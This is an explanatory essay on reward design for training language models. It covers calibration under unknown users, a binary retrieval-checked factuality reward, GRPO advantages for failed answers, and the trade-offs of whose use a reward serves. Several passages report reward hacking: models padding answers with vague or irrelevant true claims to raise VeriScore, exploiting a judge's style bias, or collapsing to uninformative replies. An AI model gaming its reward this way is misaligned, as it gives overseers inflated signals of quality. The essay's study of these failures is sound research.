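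Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* that a perfectly specified model is rare in practice. They show that the better method depends on the size of the model's error relative to the noise in the data. In the first pharmacist's case, with 50 days of records, decision-focused learning starts to do better when the assumed standard deviation is about 16% too low. With 5,000 days, an error of 1.6% is enough. More data therefore favours decision-focused learning unless the model is almost exactly right. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) also find that fitting first can do better when the model is nearly well specified.

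It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. The proofs assume that a single setting of the model's parameters is best, but a neural network can usually make the same predictions with many settings. Still, Shu and colleagues' experiment resembles the misspecified case, because training on correctness produced an accurate classifier whose hints barely helped readers.

### Forecasts for users with unknown needs

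A single scoring rule may not make a model's stated confidence useful to every user. RLCR's Brier score averages users' losses over every threshold, so the average can be good even when the result for one group of users is bad.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers. It states 20% confidence for half of them, and 20% of those are right. For the other half it states 95%, but only 80% are right. Its average Brier penalty is 0.17, compared with 0.25 if it had stated its overall accuracy of 50% every time. Yet the coach driver, whose threshold is 90%, would lose an average of 1.0 per answer on the 500 confident ones. If the chatbot had always said 50%, he would have ignored it and lost nothing.

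Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove in *U-Calibration* that optimising forecasts for one scoring rule cannot rule out such losses for every possible user. Well-calibrated forecasts can, but calibration may take a long time to achieve, so they propose the less demanding goal of keeping *U-calibration error* low. This error is the largest loss under any bounded proper scoring rule, compared with always stating the overall frequency of the event. Their method keeps the error, added up over T forecasts, to roughly the square root of T, so the loss per forecast shrinks towards zero as T grows. The error can be estimated within a factor of two by checking only scoring rules that match a single threshold, like the reader's or the driver's.

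This guarantee is weak, because a chatbot that always stated its overall accuracy would fully meet it. A designer would also need to reward informative forecasts.

Serving everyone is harder when an event has many possible outcomes, such as the diagnosis of a mark on the skin. Full calibration then requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes *decision calibration*, which requires only that a chosen set of decision-makers cannot distinguish the predicted probabilities from the true ones. Roughly, each of them can use the predictions to correctly work out their average loss. If each has a limited number of actions, the amount of data required grows much more slowly. The method improved decisions in tests on skin lesions and everyday photographs. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*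 (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when each decision-maker has only two actions, so enough data alone does not make it practical.

These results support general rewards for accurate probabilities, but not a bare reward of 1 or 0 for correctness. They also assume that all users care about the same event, such as drowsiness.

### Keeping a model's other abilities

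Training a model for one goal can damage its existing abilities, and a simple reward may damage them less. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested this with a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. They collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt. During training, a search program picks the most relevant passages from these pages, and a 32-billion-parameter model compares them with the whole response. The reward is 1 if this model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. A penalty of strength β discourages the model being trained from moving too far from the original.

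"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, while a guess with a chance p of being right earns about p. The reward alone would therefore favour never answering. The penalty counteracts this because the original model usually answers.

The version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML includes a theoretical claim that the method makes responses with errors less common while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. This is easy to see if training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty. The probability of response y then becomes proportional to

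p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is its probability before training and r(y) is its reward. RCO's target for critiques has the same form. Every error-free response has the same reward, so its probability is multiplied by the same factor.

Suppose the coach driver's chatbot gives a short correct reply 20% of the time, a detailed correct reply 10% and wrong replies 70%, and β is 0.5. After training with a yes-or-no reward, these shares become 51%, 25% and 24%. The short reply is still twice as common as the detailed one. A graded reward might give the detailed reply only 0.8 because the web pages don't confirm one of its five claims. The short reply would then become three times as common as the detailed one, although both are correct.

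But preserving the distribution of error-free responses does not preserve the typical length of a response. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a response with one claim is free of errors 90% of the time, and one with ten claims only 35% of the time. If the model originally wrote equal numbers of both, 72% of its error-free responses would be short, one-claim responses.

Chen and colleagues compared their reward with two graded ones. One is a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The other, VeriScore, is the share of a response's claims that web pages support. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares open-ended responses. The last column is an average over ten tests, including AlpacaEval.

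| Reward | False claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced errors the most and had little effect on the model's other abilities. After training, the model's biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.6, down from 8.8). With VeriScore, the model learned to raise its score by adding vague, obviously true statements or true but irrelevant facts.

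The yes-or-no format only partly explains this success. When Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore to a yes or no with a pass mark of 0.5, the generator's other abilities still suffered. When the original checking model rated responses from 0 to 10 instead, the generator exploited that model's bias towards certain styles. Both the two-value scale and the judging of the whole response seem to have mattered. In Zhang and colleagues' rubric experiments, by contrast, finer scores usually helped when the judge was strong.

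The binary reward can also fail. With too small a β, the model learned to give short, uninformative responses. The ICML version's summary for general readers overstates the case by saying that models cannot cheat in this way. The researchers stopped training if the score on any ability test fell by more than 10%, so the good results on those tests are partly due to this rule. The reward also does not penalize false claims that the retrieved pages do not contradict.

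The effect of the training on users depends on how much they lose from a wrong answer. On a set of questions about obscure facts, training reduced wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8%, mainly because the model said "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions. Right answers also fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. For a user like the reader, who acts on every answer and loses 1 when it is wrong, the average result per question improves from −0.51 to −0.09. For the coach driver, it improves from −6.2 to −2.2. Both would still do better to ignore the model. Someone who loses nothing from a wrong answer would be slightly worse off after the training.

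The method relies on a model that is already useful. Qwen3's earlier training had taught it to write helpful responses, and the penalty preserved much of that ability. So the results are a good reason to keep a later round of training simple, but they don't show that a developer could ignore use in every round of training.

### When failed answers get a positive advantage

Graded rewards can cause a further problem under GRPO. Garg and Venkatesh (2025) point out in *The Peril of Preference* that a failed answer can still score above its group's average, and GRPO then makes that answer more likely.

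Suppose a judge grades eight answers from 0 to 10, and an answer needs 6 to be acceptable. The grades are 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 2. Subtracting the average from each grade gives advantages of 3, 2, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1 and −2. This leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change any signs.

| Grade | Advantage with the group average | Advantage with a minimum of 6 |
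|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | −1 |
| 4 | +2 | −2 |
| 2 (two answers) | 0 | −4 |
| 1 (three answers) | −1 | −5 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |

All eight answers failed, but GRPO reinforces two of them. This cannot happen if acceptable answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, because a 0 is never above the average. However, all eight answers would then get 0, and the model would learn nothing from this group.

The last column shows CoRPO, the correction that Garg and Venkatesh propose. It subtracts the group's average or the minimum acceptable grade, whichever is higher. Every failed answer then has a negative advantage, but a near miss is penalised less than a terrible answer. Once the average rises above 6, CoRPO compares answers with the average again. In a group with an average of 7, an answer graded 6 would have an advantage of −1, so training would still push the model to improve on merely acceptable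 answers.

To find out how common the problem is, Garg and Venkatesh examined 512 outputs from an eight-billion-parameter model early in its training to judge computer programs. Of these, 18% were failures with a positive advantage.

The effect on the final model was less clear. On pairs with only one correct program, the model trained with CoRPO picked it less often than the one trained with GRPO when it came first (83.2% against 87.1%) and equally often when it came second (86.3%). CoRPO scored about 6 points higher both on pairs where both programs were right and on pairs where both were wrong. But judging from the percentages, there were only 48 and 50 such pairs, so each gain amounts to three pairs. The researchers also note that CoRPO made smaller updates to the model, which slowed learning on the main task.

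This only weakly supports simple rewards, because a small change to the formula prevents the problem and the experiment did not include a 1-or-0 reward. Reinforcing a near miss may also be useful when a model almost never gives a fully acceptable answer.

### Collecting decisions and choosing users

The pharmacist can calculate the cost of any order from his sales records, so decision-focused learning requires no extra data. With human readers, a designer has to observe what they do. Shu and colleagues needed four months to collect 21,263 decisions for a single task. If each decision cost £1 to collect and the training then made each later decision worth 10p more, it would take about 210,000 later decisions to recover the cost of the data. That may be worthwhile for a popular medical chatbot, but not for a tool with a few hundred users.

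A use-sensitive reward also requires somebody to decide whose use counts. In the hay-fever example, acting on a reassurance with an 80% chance of being right is worth +0.6 to each reader and −1.0 to each driver. If the chatbot cannot tell them apart and 30% of them are drivers, the average is +0.12, so a reward based on the average favours reassuring everyone, which benefits the readers at the drivers' expense. Reassuring everyone stops being the better choice on average only when drivers make up more than 37.5% of users. A designer who cared most about the worst-off group would have the chatbot send everyone to the pharmacist, even if only 1% were drivers.

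Some of the people affected are not users. The driver's forty passengers never talk to the chatbot, so their interests affect the reward only if the designer counts harm to them when setting the penalty for an error.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise still favours some users over others, because it suits those who lose nothing from errors. Chen and colleagues' reward gives 1 for a right answer or "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A right answer therefore earns no more than "I don't know", which suits users who gain nothing from right answers and only want to avoid wrong ones.

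Users could make part of the choice themselves. *RLBFF* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that lets users specify, when they use it, which principles matter to them. A driver could choose a principle about mentioning risks, and the reward model could then help select the best of several finished answers. But if everyone shares one generator, its developer still has to choose the principles used to train it.

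### Where each argument is strongest

| Argument for a simple reward | Stronger when | Weaker when |
|---|---|---|
| It serves many uses | Users are varied and unknown but need the same facts | There is one known use, and the model's errors affect it |
| It preserves other abilities | The model is already helpful, and a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour | Training has to teach the model to be helpful |
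| It is more stable | Grades are easy to exploit, or failed answers often beat the average | Fully acceptable answers are very rare |
| It avoids collecting decisions | Errors are cheap, or few people will use the model | Errors are costly, and many people will make the same kind of decision |

A general chatbot can meet both sets of conditions in one afternoon, helping one person name a shop and another decide whether to take a tablet before driving. Its developer could use a general reward for correctness and stated confidence in most training, and collect data on decisions only for the few subjects where mistakes do the most harm.
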